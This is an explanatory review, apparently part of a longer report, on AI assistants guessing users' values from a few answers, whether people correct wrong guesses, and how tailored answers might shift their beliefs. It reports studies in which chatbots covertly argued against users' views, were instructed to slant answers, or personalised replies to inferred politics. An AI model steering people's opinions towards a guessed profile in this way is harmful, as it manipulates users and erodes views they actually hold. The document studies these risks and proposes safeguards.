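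Refusing to guess often replaces the person's likely view with the developer's default. If Joan asks for five charities and the assistant ignores what it has inferred about her, its choice will depend on what the developer built in or what the model picked up in training. That choice may suit the developer's staff better than Joan. If a guess based on her answers is more accurate than the default, refusing to use it serves her worse. Whether the guess is more accurate needs testing, since Ahn and colleagues found that language models' guesses were less accurate than the population's average answer. The assistant can also avoid both the guess and the default by offering a wider range of charities or asking what she cares about.

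Asking more questions also has a drawback, because some people have less time to answer them. At ten seconds a question, a 290-question survey takes about 48 minutes. A retired lawyer might have time for that, but a nurse with small children and a second job probably doesn't. If assistants worked well only for people who finished the survey, they would exclude many of the people with the least time. Guessing gives those people some of the benefit after two or three answers. But they then have more guesses to check than people who finished the survey, and less time to check them.

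### Do people feel too special to be scored?

Many people dislike the idea of AI judging their values at all. *Humans Feel Too Special for Machines to Score Their Morals* (Purcell and Bonnefon, 2022) studied attitudes to systems that would score people's moral traits, such as bravery or sexism. In a representative British sample of 446 people, about 40% found such scoring unacceptable and 26% found it acceptable. The better people expected the scores to be, the more acceptable they found them.

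Purcell and Bonnefon suspected that people expect poor scores because they think their own morals are unusual. Using answers from 131,015 Americans, they defined 16 moral profiles according to whether a person scored high or low on care, fairness, loyalty and authority. Another 495 people answered the same 30 questions and saw a summary of their own profile. They then looked at a chart with 16 unlabelled bars, one for the frequency of each profile, and guessed which bar was theirs. Of these people, 88% picked a bar that was too low, underestimating how common their profile was. A similar group also underestimated, even though the researchers paid for correct guesses.

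In a final study of 506 people, most thought AI would do worse with unique moral profiles than with typical ones. The more strongly they thought so, the worse they expected it to do with their own.

The 88% figure probably exaggerates the bias. Most people have one of the more common profiles, so even random guesses would be too low more often than too high. But very few participants picked any of the tallest bars, which suggests the bias is real. The 16 profiles are also broad. Joan could easily share one with a woman at her church who supports executions and wants fewer immigrants, so a person can have a common moral profile and still hold a rare combination of opinions.

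Participants had good reason to think that AI would do worse with unusual people, but many were wrong only about whether they were unusual themselves. A developer therefore can't find the people its system misjudges by looking for users who feel misunderstood, because a typical user may feel that way as strongly as Joan does.

Attitudes may also depend on what the scores are used for. PsyPost's *People believe their moral traits are too distinct for AI to judge, study finds* (2023) notes that the research used abstract scenarios rather than specific settings such as job applications or dating. Joan might accept guesses from an assistant trying to help her and resent the same guesses from an employer.

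## Do people correct a profile that has been filled in for them?

A company that lets its assistant guess Joan's values will probably also let her review and change the guesses. The wrong guesses would do little more than take up a few minutes of her time if she fixed them all, but to do that she has to open the profile, notice which entries are wrong and take the trouble to change them.

### How often do people look?

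The closest field evidence comes from *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), which describes a website where AI agents take part in deliberations for absent users. Each agent interviews its user, keeps a written record of the user's views and uses it to state opinions on new topics. Users can edit the record and any opinion at any time. Every week, the site emails them the recent action by their agent that a language model rated most likely to misrepresent them, with a link to the page where they can correct it. Of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one.

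The opinions probably weren't all accurate. Those that agents wrote from the record alone were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic (average similarity 0.745 compared with 0.649). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. The agents seem to have flattened differences between people, although the comparison includes only 33 opinions from interviews.

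The weekly email can also fail to reveal errors in the stored record, because the language model checks each action against that record. If Joan's record wrongly listed her as wanting fewer immigrants, an opinion based on that entry would appear to match her views, and the email would probably not mention it.

Some users may not have cared what their agent wrote on an experimental website. Joan has more reason to read a letter to her senator, but she still may not search her profile for mistakes until something goes wrong.

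### Defaults and anchors

Suppose Joan does open her profile. Changing an entry takes effort, so the guess acts as a default, the option that applies if a person does nothing. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found that defaults had an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. If half of people would otherwise choose an option, an effect of that size would raise the share to about 77%.

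The effect of defaults varied a lot between studies, and a few found none. Defaults had a stronger effect when people saw them as a recommendation or as something they already had. An entry in a value profile could seem like both, since the assistant proposes it and presents it as Joan's own view. But these studies were about choices such as purchases and enrolments, and Joan may be less willing to leave a wrong opinion in her profile than to stay in a pension plan she hasn't read about.

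A guess can also influence people who do change it. People's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel had stopped at 10, and 45% when it had stopped at 65. If Joan would have answered 5 on a five-point immigration question but finds a 2 already filled in, she might change it to 4 and feel that she has corrected it.

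Counting edits would overstate how well a review works, because an edited answer can still lean towards the number shown. Researchers could separate this anchoring effect from a default effect, where people leave entries unchanged, by randomly assigning different guesses to different people.

In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (Shang, Cutrell and colleagues, 2026), twenty employees of one organisation rated their own communication style. They then saw their ratings next to scores that a language model had worked out from 90 days of their meetings and messages, with excerpts as evidence. Participants agreed with the model in 141 of 411 reviews of individual traits. When they disagreed and came to a clear decision, they kept their own rating 142 times, compromised 42 times and adopted the model's score 31 times.

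So people stood by their own answer in about two thirds of these disagreements. The compromises might reflect anchoring, but the excerpts also gave participants good reasons to reconsider. One participant had underrated how tense they got at work, until the transcript of a difficult meeting reminded them how uneasy they had felt. The assistant has no such evidence to show Joan about her views on immigration, only her answers about church and abortion. Participants were also paid $100 for a two-hour session with a researcher on the call, and few people will review a profile that carefully at home.

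### Descriptions that fit almost anyone

People tend to accept vague descriptions of themselves, especially flattering ones, whether or not they are accurate. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect. In 1949 Bertram Forer reported giving his students what they thought were individual personality sketches. Every student received the same text, and on average they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5.

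This matters most for profiles written in prose. "Cares about family and fairness, but thinks for herself" would suit Joan and most of her neighbours. She has no reason to correct it, and it may make her trust the more specific guesses below it. A specific guess such as "Wants fewer immigrants" is neither vague nor flattering, so the Barnum effect does little directly to stop her from correcting it.

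Agreement with a general description is weak evidence that a system has understood someone. In *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), three users looked at profiles that a system had learned from their behaviour, describing how they liked it to consult them. All three generally agreed with their profiles, one of them with "the broad strokes". Researchers would also have to show people somebody else's profile to find out how much that agreement means.

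Flattery may also have affected Shang and colleagues' results. Their model tended to overrate socially desirable traits. It scored people's preciseness 1.69 points higher on a five-point scale than they did themselves, and some participants decided after reading the evidence that they had been too hard on themselves. They may have been right, but people are less likely to correct a model's errors when those errors flatter them.

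### Defending an answer one never gave

People who review a profile can leave even a specific and unflattering error uncorrected. In experiments on choice blindness, researchers secretly change people's answers, show them the changed versions and see whether they notice.

Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, ran an experiment during the 2010 Swedish election campaign. They asked people in Malmö and Lund how they intended to vote and how far they agreed with 12 statements on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, such as raising petrol taxes. For 113 people, the experimenter secretly filled in a second form that favoured the opposite side while they were answering, then stuck it over their original answers by sleight of hand. Another 47 people got their own answers back.

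The experimenters altered an average of 6.8 of each person's 12 answers, then asked each person to explain roughly four of the altered ones. People corrected only 22% of these, and 47% of participants corrected none. Those who corrected any assumed they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale, and only one person suspected a trick. Many participants argued knowledgeably for positions they hadn't taken.

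The experimenter then added up the answers to show which coalition the person favoured. For 92% of participants, the total still contradicted their original position, and all of them accepted it as their own. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the adding was done in front of them and anyone who had accepted the separate answers had little reason to dispute the sum. But it did affect how they said they would vote. On a 100-millimetre scale, voting intentions moved an average of 15.9 millimetres towards the false total, compared with 1.7 among people whose answers were left alone. One in ten switched from one coalition to the other. (Hall and colleagues also report that 48% were willing to consider a switch, but that includes 12% who were undecided both before and after.)

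In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) repeated the trick on a tablet with 140 people at a Swedish university. The software moved two of each person's answers across the midpoint of the scale. Every answer had a "change" button beside it, and the experimenter pointed it out to anyone who hesitated. Participants still accepted 52% of the altered answers.

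They rated the same issues again. Of the altered answers they had accepted, 73% were on the false side of the scale a few minutes later and 41% were still there after a week. Only about one in ten of the unaltered answers had crossed the midpoint at either time.

The 41% probably overstates the effect of the trick. People were more likely to accept a false answer if they had been unsure of their real one, and weak opinions can drift without any trick. A fairer comparison includes every altered answer, whether or not the person corrected it. Within minutes, these answers had moved an average of about 13 millimetres further towards the false side than unaltered answers had. After a week, the difference was about 5 millimetres.

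Half of the participants only read out and confirmed their answers, while the other half also explained them. Explaining didn't clearly affect how many alterations people caught. But among those who accepted a false answer, explaining it moved their opinion about 10 millimetres further in the next rating. Psychologists call such sincere but invented explanations confabulation. Strandberg and colleagues replicated the main findings with another 232 people.

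| Experiment | Altered answers corrected | Linked to correction | Not linked to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall and colleagues | 22% | Nothing measured | Political engagement, certainty, age |
| Strandberg and colleagues | 48% | Strong, confident opinions; analytical skill (in the replication) | Political involvement (in the replication) |

*Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes a similar test with 118 people, who corrected 58.4% of the alterations. They were more likely to correct an alteration when their original opinion was more extreme. No other trait or attitude the study measured predicted correction, including political awareness and enjoyment of thinking hard. Joan might therefore catch a mistake about abortion, where she has a firm view, and miss one about health care funding, even if she follows the news closely.

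### Answers that were never there

All of these participants saw false versions of answers they had given. Joan's profile contains guesses about how she would answer questions nobody has asked her, and this difference could help or hurt her.

Joan can correct a profile more easily if she knows that software guessed the entries. The Swedish participants remembered filling in the form, so they had good reason to trust what was on it. Joan can reject a guess about her opinion on immigration without doubting her memory or admitting that she filled in a form wrongly. This advantage disappears if the profile presents guesses and answers in the same format.

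However, the Swedish participants had considered each question a few minutes earlier and could in principle have remembered their answers. If Joan has never thought about an issue, she has nothing to compare the guess with. She may accept it because it sounds plausible, and find reasons for it afterwards.

*Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Chan, Doyle and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments in which people chose which of two patients should get a donated kidney, usually weighing a longer life expectancy against more dependent children. At some point they read an assessment of their priorities, supposedly by an AI but in fact chosen at random. In the first study, 91 people made ten choices, were told that they cared a lot about one of the two factors, and then made the same choices again. The assessment had no detectable effect.

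In the second study, 322 people answered questions about other factors, such as race, and most of them read an assessment before making any choices. This is closer to a completed profile, because the assessment described a preference they had not been asked about. People who were told that they put life expectancy first favoured it in 56% of their choices, while people who read no assessment favoured it in 45% of theirs. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and telling people that they put dependents first had no clear effect.

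When the researchers asked some participants whether the assessment was right, roughly seven in ten said yes, although a random assessment should be right only about half the time. In the third study, a claim about life expectancy again had no significant effect when it came from the supposed AI, but the same claim had a significant effect when it came from "expert psychologists".

These results fit the idea that people are easier to influence before they have made up their minds, but they don't establish it. The choices in the second study were also more complicated than those in the first, which may have left more room for influence. And people in 2020 had much less experience with AI systems that seemed to know them.

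Nobody knows whether people correct wrong guesses more or less often than altered answers. If the rates were similar, someone with five wrong guesses in her profile would fix one to three of them.

### Values inferred from a month of chats

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about values. Twenty people, aged 23 on average, chatted for about a month with a bot called Day, which behaved like a curious friend and had no instructions to look for values. They also filled in the 57-item Schwartz questionnaire that Poole and Jahanbakhsh use. A language model then answered the same questionnaire for each participant, based on their chats. Each participant examined the model's answers and reasons in a two-hour interview.

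The model matched people's own answers exactly 30% of the time and came within one point on the six-point scale 64% of the time. Across the questionnaire's 19 values, its scores correlated with theirs at about 0.58. Some of that correlation would arise because most people rate certain values highly. The model systematically overestimated self-direction, the wish to think and act independently, and underestimated tradition. It might have been less accurate for a more religious group. For someone like Joan, underestimating how much she values tradition would be a serious mistake, and a different one from assuming that she follows tradition on every issue.

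Participants looked at two unlabelled charts, one based on their own questionnaire answers and one on the model's, and chose the one that represented them better. Fifteen picked their own and five picked the model's. The model may have been right about some of those five, though their choice doesn't prove it. One of the five realised she had misread several questions, and another said that Koreans tend to choose the middle of a scale.

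In other cases, the model's explanation seems to have led people to abandon a sound answer. One man had rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5 out of 6. The model gave him a 2 because the subject had never come up in his chats, with the explanation that he didn't really think about it. He replied, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." The model had taken his not mentioning the subject to mean that he didn't care about it, and he accepted this despite his own earlier rating.

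Some people were less easily persuaded. Another participant laughed when the model cited his cheap kebab lunch as evidence that he didn't care about wealth. People objected when the model missed cultural nuance, exaggerated how strongly they held a value, or fell back on archetypes, much as Joan objected to being treated as a type. One participant noticed that, on subjects he had never discussed, the model assumed he put technology and mathematics above everything else.

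The interviews also included a check for the Barnum effect. Participants rated answers that a model had written in their voice, without knowing what each was based on. On a scale from 0% ("not like me at all") to 100%, answers based on their chats averaged 77%, answers based on random values 51%, and answers based on the opposite of their values 35%. Participants could clearly tell a good imitation from a random one, but some gave the random answers middling scores because they were pleasant and general.

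By the end, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues treat this as a finding about perception. A convincing explanation can lead more people to agree without making the system's guesses more accurate, and people who believe a system understands them may check its guesses less.

### Designs that might help

No published experiment appears to have filled in people's value profiles from a few answers and then counted how many of the wrong guesses people corrected. The evidence for the designs below is therefore indirect, and nobody seems to have compared those designs with an ordinary review screen.

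One option is to leave doubtful entries blank, so that doing nothing doesn't endorse a guess. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (Chan, Di and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this with 88 online workers. After each worker had answered questions about themselves and about social and political issues, GPT-4o predicted 43 more answers on a seven-point scale. The system filled in only the answers to which the model gave a probability above 75%, which were 51% of the total, and left the rest to the worker. The filled-in answers were off by 0.97 points on average, compared with 1.47 for the predictions it held back.

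So the system mostly left blanks in sensible places. But the workers answered every question before they saw the system's guess, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have corrected a wrong entry. Blanks also wouldn't help when the system gives a wrong answer a high probability. In the invented population with two types, the system gives a 79% probability that Joan doesn't want more immigration, which is above the 75% threshold.

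A profile could also keep guesses apart from answers. Chatbots already let users read and delete stored information, but *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) points out that an inference goes beyond anything the user has stated. Yun and colleagues suggest, but did not test, showing stated and inferred values side by side, with links to the evidence and reasons why the inference might be wrong. A label such as "guessed from your answers about church and abortion" would at least keep Joan from mistaking the guess for something she had said, and it would show her how little evidence was behind it. Adding a confidence percentage might backfire, since some users stop answering questions when a system looks certain.

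Having people answer before they see the guess has better support. Shang and colleagues' participants did this and mostly stood by their own ratings, though the man in Yun and colleagues' study also answered first and did not stand by his. But once Joan has answered a question, the system no longer needs to guess her answer, so answering first is more useful as a spot check. Suppose an assistant hides its guesses and asks five of the questions outright. If its guesses are right 75% of the time for a typical user and 40% of the time for Joan, and the errors are independent, the chance that it gets three or more of the five wrong is about 10% for a typical user and about 68% for Joan. If it does get that many wrong for Joan, it could stop relying on its other guesses about her.

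Low and colleagues suggest asking for corrections while people are already using the site, in addition to sending the weekly email. An assistant could ask Joan about immigration just before it drafts her letter, when the answer matters to her. The question should be open, because "You'd like fewer immigrants, is that right?" brings back the default and the anchor.

Even a high rate of confirmation would be hard to interpret. *PRISM-X* (2026) had 530 people reread descriptions they had written about 22 months earlier of how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that the descriptions still represented their preferences. Since the descriptions were genuine, most of these people may well have had stable preferences. But Hall and colleagues' participants also endorsed what they were shown, even though it was false. Asking people to answer afresh, without showing them the old text, would distinguish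 stable preferences from a tendency to endorse whatever is shown.

A convenient way to correct a profile can work poorly for people whose views don't all fall on one side. One participant in *Elicitive User Interfaces* found it "extra effort" to choose among individual options and preferred a slider that described him in general. A slider from liberal to conservative would be quick to use, but it would change all the guesses about Joan together. Moving it far enough to correct the guess about immigration might make the correct guess about her gun wrong, and no setting would describe her.

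Finally, a correction has to last and reach everything that depends on it. In interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), one user of AI companions said that the AI treated them as introverted in every situation, and that explicit corrections could help. In another user's role-play, the AI went back to treating a character as a weak student after the character's grades had improved. On Low and colleagues' site, a correction to the record changes what an agent writes in future but not the opinions it has already written, so the user has to find and fix each one. The site also can't tell whether a user who edits an opinion is correcting the agent or has changed their mind, and Low and colleagues propose asking the user. If Joan says that the guess about immigration was always wrong, the assistant has reason to doubt its guesses about unions and the death penalty too, because it inferred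 all three from the same two answers.

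## Can answers based on a guessed profile change what a person believes?

If Joan never notices that her profile wrongly lists her as wanting fewer immigrants, the assistant will keep tailoring its summaries and drafts to that view. After months of reading them, she might come to agree. The profile would then match her opinion, but only because the assistant's writing had helped to change her mind.

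### How the loop would work

Suppose Joan asks what a new immigration bill would do. Because the system has guessed that she wants fewer immigrants, its summary has two paragraphs on crowded schools and one sentence on families waiting for visas. She becomes slightly more worried about schools and asks about their budgets. A week later she asks for a letter about the bill, changes a few words and sends it. The system treats both the question and the letter as evidence of her views and becomes more confident in its guess.

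The company then trains its next model on the records of many users like her. In those records, churchgoers who oppose abortion agree about immigration more often than they used to, so the next model is more confident when it makes the same guess about new users.

The records can make the next model less accurate even if Joan never changes her mind, because a letter she skimmed and sent looks the same as one she agreed with. Guesses cause a similar problem if the system stores them in the same format as real answers. If the completed profiles include no churchgoer who opposes abortion and wants more immigration, a model trained on them would learn to rule out Joan's combination of views.

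### A simple model

The following model is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. A person's opinion starts at a distance d from the norm for her group, and the system's guess starts at the norm. In each round, the person moves a fraction a of the way towards the guess, and the guess moves a fraction b of the way towards the person. They eventually meet. Since the person covers a share a/(a + b) of the original distance, the part of her deviation that survives is

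surviving share = b / (a + b).

If Joan's opinion on immigration is 5 on a five-point scale and the norm for her type is 2, then d is 3. With a at 0.02 and b at 0.10, her opinion moves from 5 to 4.94 in the first round, and the system's guess moves from 2 to 2.3. The table shows where her opinion ends up, depending on how fast the system learns about her.

| a | b | Deviation that survives | Joan's final opinion | Rounds until half the change has happened |
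|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 83% | 4.5 | About 5 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 33% | 3 | About 23 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0% | 2 | About 34 |

Joan is equally easy to influence in all three rows, but the system learns a different amount from her in each. If it asked her about immigration directly and relied on her answer, b would be close to 1 and she would keep about 98% of her deviation.

In the first two rows, the guess ends up exactly right. An auditor checking the system at that point would find no error, even though Joan has lost up to two thirds of what made her view unusual. To detect the change, the auditor would need a record of her opinion from before she used the assistant.

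The same process would make a whole population more uniform. Suppose people's types explain 20% of the variation in their opinions on immigration, and everyone's opinion moves the same fraction of the way toward the average for their type. Types would then explain about 26% of the variation if people kept 83% of their distance from that average, and about 69% if they kept 33%. Guesses based on type would become more accurate, and the company might credit its model for the improvement.

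The model leaves out the possibility that Joan will argue with the assistant, ignore it or stop using it. It also leaves out her conversations with her parish priest, her union and the refugee families near her church, some of whom will pull her back towards her original opinion. Even if she moves only a small fraction of the way back in each round, she eventually returns fully to that opinion as long as the guess keeps moving towards her, though this may take hundreds of rounds. If most of the people she talks to fit her type, however, they can pull her further towards it.

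### Do answers follow a guessed profile?

Chatbots do fit their answers to a user's implied politics, at least to some extent. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), Karadal and Keküllüoğlu gave ChatGPT four statements from an imaginary user, on abortion, gun rights, vaccination and diversity programmes, then asked it eight questions about other subjects. The statements matched the views of either Republican or Democratic voters but never named a party. Answers to the Republican-leaning user focused more on the "economy" and the "local", while answers to the Democratic-leaning user focused more on "democracy" and the "global".

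This is close to what happens to Joan, since a few known answers affected ChatGPT's replies on subjects the user had never mentioned. But it was a small study of GPT-4o, now an old model, and the analysis was mostly qualitative. Each imaginary user also took the same side on all four issues, so the study didn't test how ChatGPT responds to someone with mixed views.

It did show that ChatGPT's memory recorded what a user cares about erratically. ChatGPT stored nothing when the researchers repeated bare statements up to ten times, or after 11 prompts in favour of gun rights. It stored the Democratic-leaning user's view on abortion after eight prompts, once the researchers discussed their reasons. In the model's terms, b can be very low for a subject that the user brings up repeatedly.

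*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a study by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), tested real accounts just before the US midterm elections. Each of 160 people in five states with close Senate races asked ChatGPT the same political questions four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two other language models rated the slant of every answer on a seven-point scale, with no information about which answers had used memory.

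With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. They were at least a point closer to that party 19% of the time and at least a point further away 14% of the time. The slant came from what the answers emphasised. Answers to Democrats named the Republican candidate first 48% of the time, down from 56%. The sources were no more partisan, and ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

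A week after the election, CITP repeated the test with 167 people for *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you* (2026). The pull towards the user's party was 0.08 standard deviations, which could be due to chance (p = 0.07). ChatGPT now named a better match in 34 of 616 answers about whom the user should have voted for, but it did so equally often with memory on and off.

Both analyses are preliminary, and the effects are small. Some users had probably told ChatGPT their politics in earlier conversations, so the slant may not always have come from a guess. CITP also compared users by party, which is weak evidence about someone like Joan, who could get answers slanted towards her party on the issues where she disagrees with it.

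### Do slanted answers change people's minds?

The experiments closest to Joan's letter are about autocomplete. Williams-Ceci and colleagues had people write short essays with an AI that suggested how to continue a sentence, and they instructed the AI to favour one side. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the AI suggested adding that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment.

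Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes two experiments with 2,582 participants in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those who saw suggestions in favour of it ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote unaided. About 30% of the people who saw suggestions accepted none of them, but their opinions also shifted. A third group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions shifted less than those of the people who saw suggestions.

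In the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, fracking or genetically modified organisms. The opinions of people who wrote with the AI again moved towards the position its suggestions favoured, while those of people who wrote without it did not. Warning people about the bias beforehand or telling them about it afterwards made no difference. About three quarters of the people who got suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced".

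Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to explain the shift. People might adjust their opinions to fit what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or remember one side's arguments more easily. The first two explanations would also fit the choice blindness experiments, where explaining a false answer moved people's opinions further. All three would apply to Joan if she edited a draft that argued for tighter limits. But the researchers measured opinions soon after the writing task, so the shift may not have lasted.

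Conversations can have similar effects. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Americans talk to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot without telling them which it was. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then submitted a final version.

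Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education funding by an average of 5.7 percentage points and gave 5.5 more to veterans. Republicans who talked to the liberal one cut public safety by 6.6 points and gave 5.0 more to education. Participants exchanged only about five messages with the chatbot on average. Just over half of those who had a biased chatbot recognised the bias. It seemed to influence them as much as those who didn't recognise it, though the sample was too small to be sure.

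In the other task, people asked about obscure policies such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. Opinions moved significantly in the chatbot's direction in five of eight comparisons with the neutral version. Two of the exceptions arose partly because the neutral chatbot had also moved people to the left. So an assistant that ignores Joan's profile can still influence her, but it would push everyone the same way instead of pushing each person towards a type.

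Fisher and colleagues told GPT-3.5-Turbo which side to take and measured opinions immediately afterwards. This slant was much more deliberate than the small differences CITP found in real accounts. The effects may last longer, though. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short persuasive conversations changed how people judged violations of moral norms, and that the changes were, if anything, larger two weeks later.

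A wrong guess may influence a person's beliefs more than a correct one. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes experiments in which an AI tried to strengthen or weaken people's stated views on issues including immigration and housing. The AI reduced their confidence in those views for up to 21 days, but there was no sign that it could increase it. If that holds for personalised assistants, a typical churchgoer who hears her own opinions repeated won't become more certain of them, but Joan, whose assistant keeps presenting the opposite of her view, might become less certain of hers.

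### Eight weeks of covert argument

The best test so far found very little buildup of these effects over time. The loop would look fairly dangerous if they did build up. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

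Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

These results allow a rough estimate of *a*. If Joan's opinion is 2 standard deviations from the guess, a shift of 0.034 closes 1.7% of the gap, so an *a* of 0.02 corresponds to about eight weeks of use. If *b* is 0.10 for the same period, Joan would eventually lose only a sixth of her deviation, and half of that change would take about ten months. If *b* is 0.01, she would eventually lose two thirds of it, but half of that change would take three and a half years. These estimates assume that small shifts accumulate without fading and that nothing else influences her, and both assumptions are doubtful.

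The covert effect also reflects both how often the subject came up and how persuasive the chatbot was when it did. Someone who uses an assistant every day to follow immigration policy would see more covert argument than someone who mostly asks for recipes. Covert argument also differs somewhat from answers based on a guessed profile. Joan's assistant would draft text in her name on the assumption that she already agreed, rather than argue against her. That is closer to the autocomplete experiments and may be more effective.

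Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026) makes a broader version of this argument in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* He describes a study of nearly 20,000 conversations in which AI systems shifted opinions by about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, but he finds no evidence of comparable persuasion outside such studies.

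That is reassuring about covert influence, but less so about cases where Joan invites persuasion. She might ask the assistant what she, in particular, should think about a bill. The assistant would then argue openly for a conclusion, which it might have chosen to fit its guess about her values. A few such conversations could change her views more than years of slightly slanted summaries.

### When people resist

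The model treats *a* as fixed, but people discount a source they distrust. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics in three rounds of conversation, and it was less persuasive when they perceived it as politically biased.

Whether a warning helps seems to depend on how specific it is. The autocomplete warnings failed, but *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a card people read before talking to a persuasive chatbot reduced persuasion on all 60 British policy issues tested. The card disclosed that the chatbot had been instructed to persuade them and showed its exact instructions. A simpler label had only a small effect.

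*Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that a warning reduced an AI's influence but didn't remove it in a visual task where the AI gave bad advice about one kind of image. In the second phase of the experiment, people who had read the warning misjudged 15% of those images, compared with 24% for people who hadn't and 6% for people who never had the AI's help.

For Joan, the equivalent of the card would be a line above the summary that says "Written for someone who wants less immigration, which is a guess." Nobody appears to have tested such a line. It would at least tell her which way the answer leaned. She might also correct the guess, which would raise b as well as lower a.

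*Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, an essay whose author discloses consulting income from Meta and a16z crypto, goes further and proposes that a chatbot give a neutral answer first, then let the user pick a political perspective from a menu so that it never has to infer one. This would make the slant visible, but a menu of political types, like a guessed profile, can miss what a person believes. Joan could choose the religious conservative's view of the bill or the progressive's, but neither would be hers. One reader of the essay asked for an option to describe themselves in their own words instead.

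### Does the system mistake its own influence for evidence?

There is much less evidence for the step where the system learns from behaviour it has influenced, though the logic is clear enough. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) presents a formal model in which a user's first prompt depends only on the user, but every later prompt also depends on the answers the user has already received. The summary therefore partly shaped Joan's follow-up question about school budgets, and a system that treats that question as independent evidence counts its own guess twice.

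*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes the same problem for whole populations, where language models keep learning from data about people's preferences while also influencing those preferences. It compares this loop with echo chambers, which recommender systems can create by repeatedly showing people the same agreeable view, and with model collapse, in which language models can get worse when developers train them on text that models wrote.

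Neither comparison fits Joan's case exactly. An echo chamber repeats what a person already likes, but her assistant would repeat preferences it had wrongly inferred. Model collapse can happen without anyone changing their opinion, so it is closer to what would happen if a company trained a model on its own completed profiles.

### Has anyone tested the whole loop?

Evidence for each step separately doesn't show that one leads to the next. Even if answers lean slightly towards a guessed type, strongly slanted answers shift opinions, and systems learn from what users do, a slight slant might shift opinions too little for any system to detect, or the shift might fade before the next conversation.

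*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) comes closest to a complete test. Fifty people looked briefly at groups of 12 faces and judged whether each group was more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

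New participants then judged each face before seeing the classifier's answer. They called 50% of the faces "sad" at the start, but averaged 56% while working with the classifier and reached 61% by the final block. Because they answered first, they weren't just copying the classifier. The bias didn't grow when other people took the classifier's place.

The classifier exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on random labels, 53% of which were "sad", it output "sad" every time. Recording the more likely answer for every member of a group has the same effect. Opinions on policy are noisy too, so a system that learns from them could exaggerate in the same way.

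The experiment didn't test the full feedback loop, because the researchers didn't retrain the classifier on the people it had influenced. It also used different people at each stage and exposed them all to the same bias, rather than one based on a guess about each person. Participants were trying to judge faces correctly, and people may defer to a machine more readily on a task with a correct answer than on immigration.

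Thaler and Wang (2026) have registered a trial, *AI-Induced Confirmation Bias*, that would test two of the steps in the same people. They plan to have 1,000 participants discuss President Trump's trade and economic policies with an AI interviewer, then predict whether his approval ratings on those issues will rise. Some will get help with the prediction from an AI that has access to their interview, and others from one that doesn't. The trial tests whether this access tilts the AI's predictions towards what a participant already expects, and whether the participant's own prediction shifts the same way. It is registered to end in September 2027. However, the AI will use views that participants have stated rather than views it has guessed, and their conclusions won't be added to its memory.

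Even a study that follows people over time may not measure whether their opinions change. *Tailored to you* (2026) examines how repeated use of personalised language models affects people, but the outcomes it measures are how much they disclose about themselves and how they feel about AI, advice and social norms. If personalisation leads people to disclose more, assistants might learn about them faster, which would protect unusual views.

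To test whether a guessed profile changes what people believe, researchers would have to measure people's opinions first, give some of them a profile that leans towards their type, and let the assistant update it from their behaviour for several months. They would then have to ask about the same opinions outside the assistant and compare the results with those of a group whose profiles contained only real answers. Such a study would be expensive. If the effect were as small as the 0.034 standard deviations from eight weeks of covert argument, a comparison of final answers alone would need about 13,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Using the earlier answers as well would reduce that number considerably.

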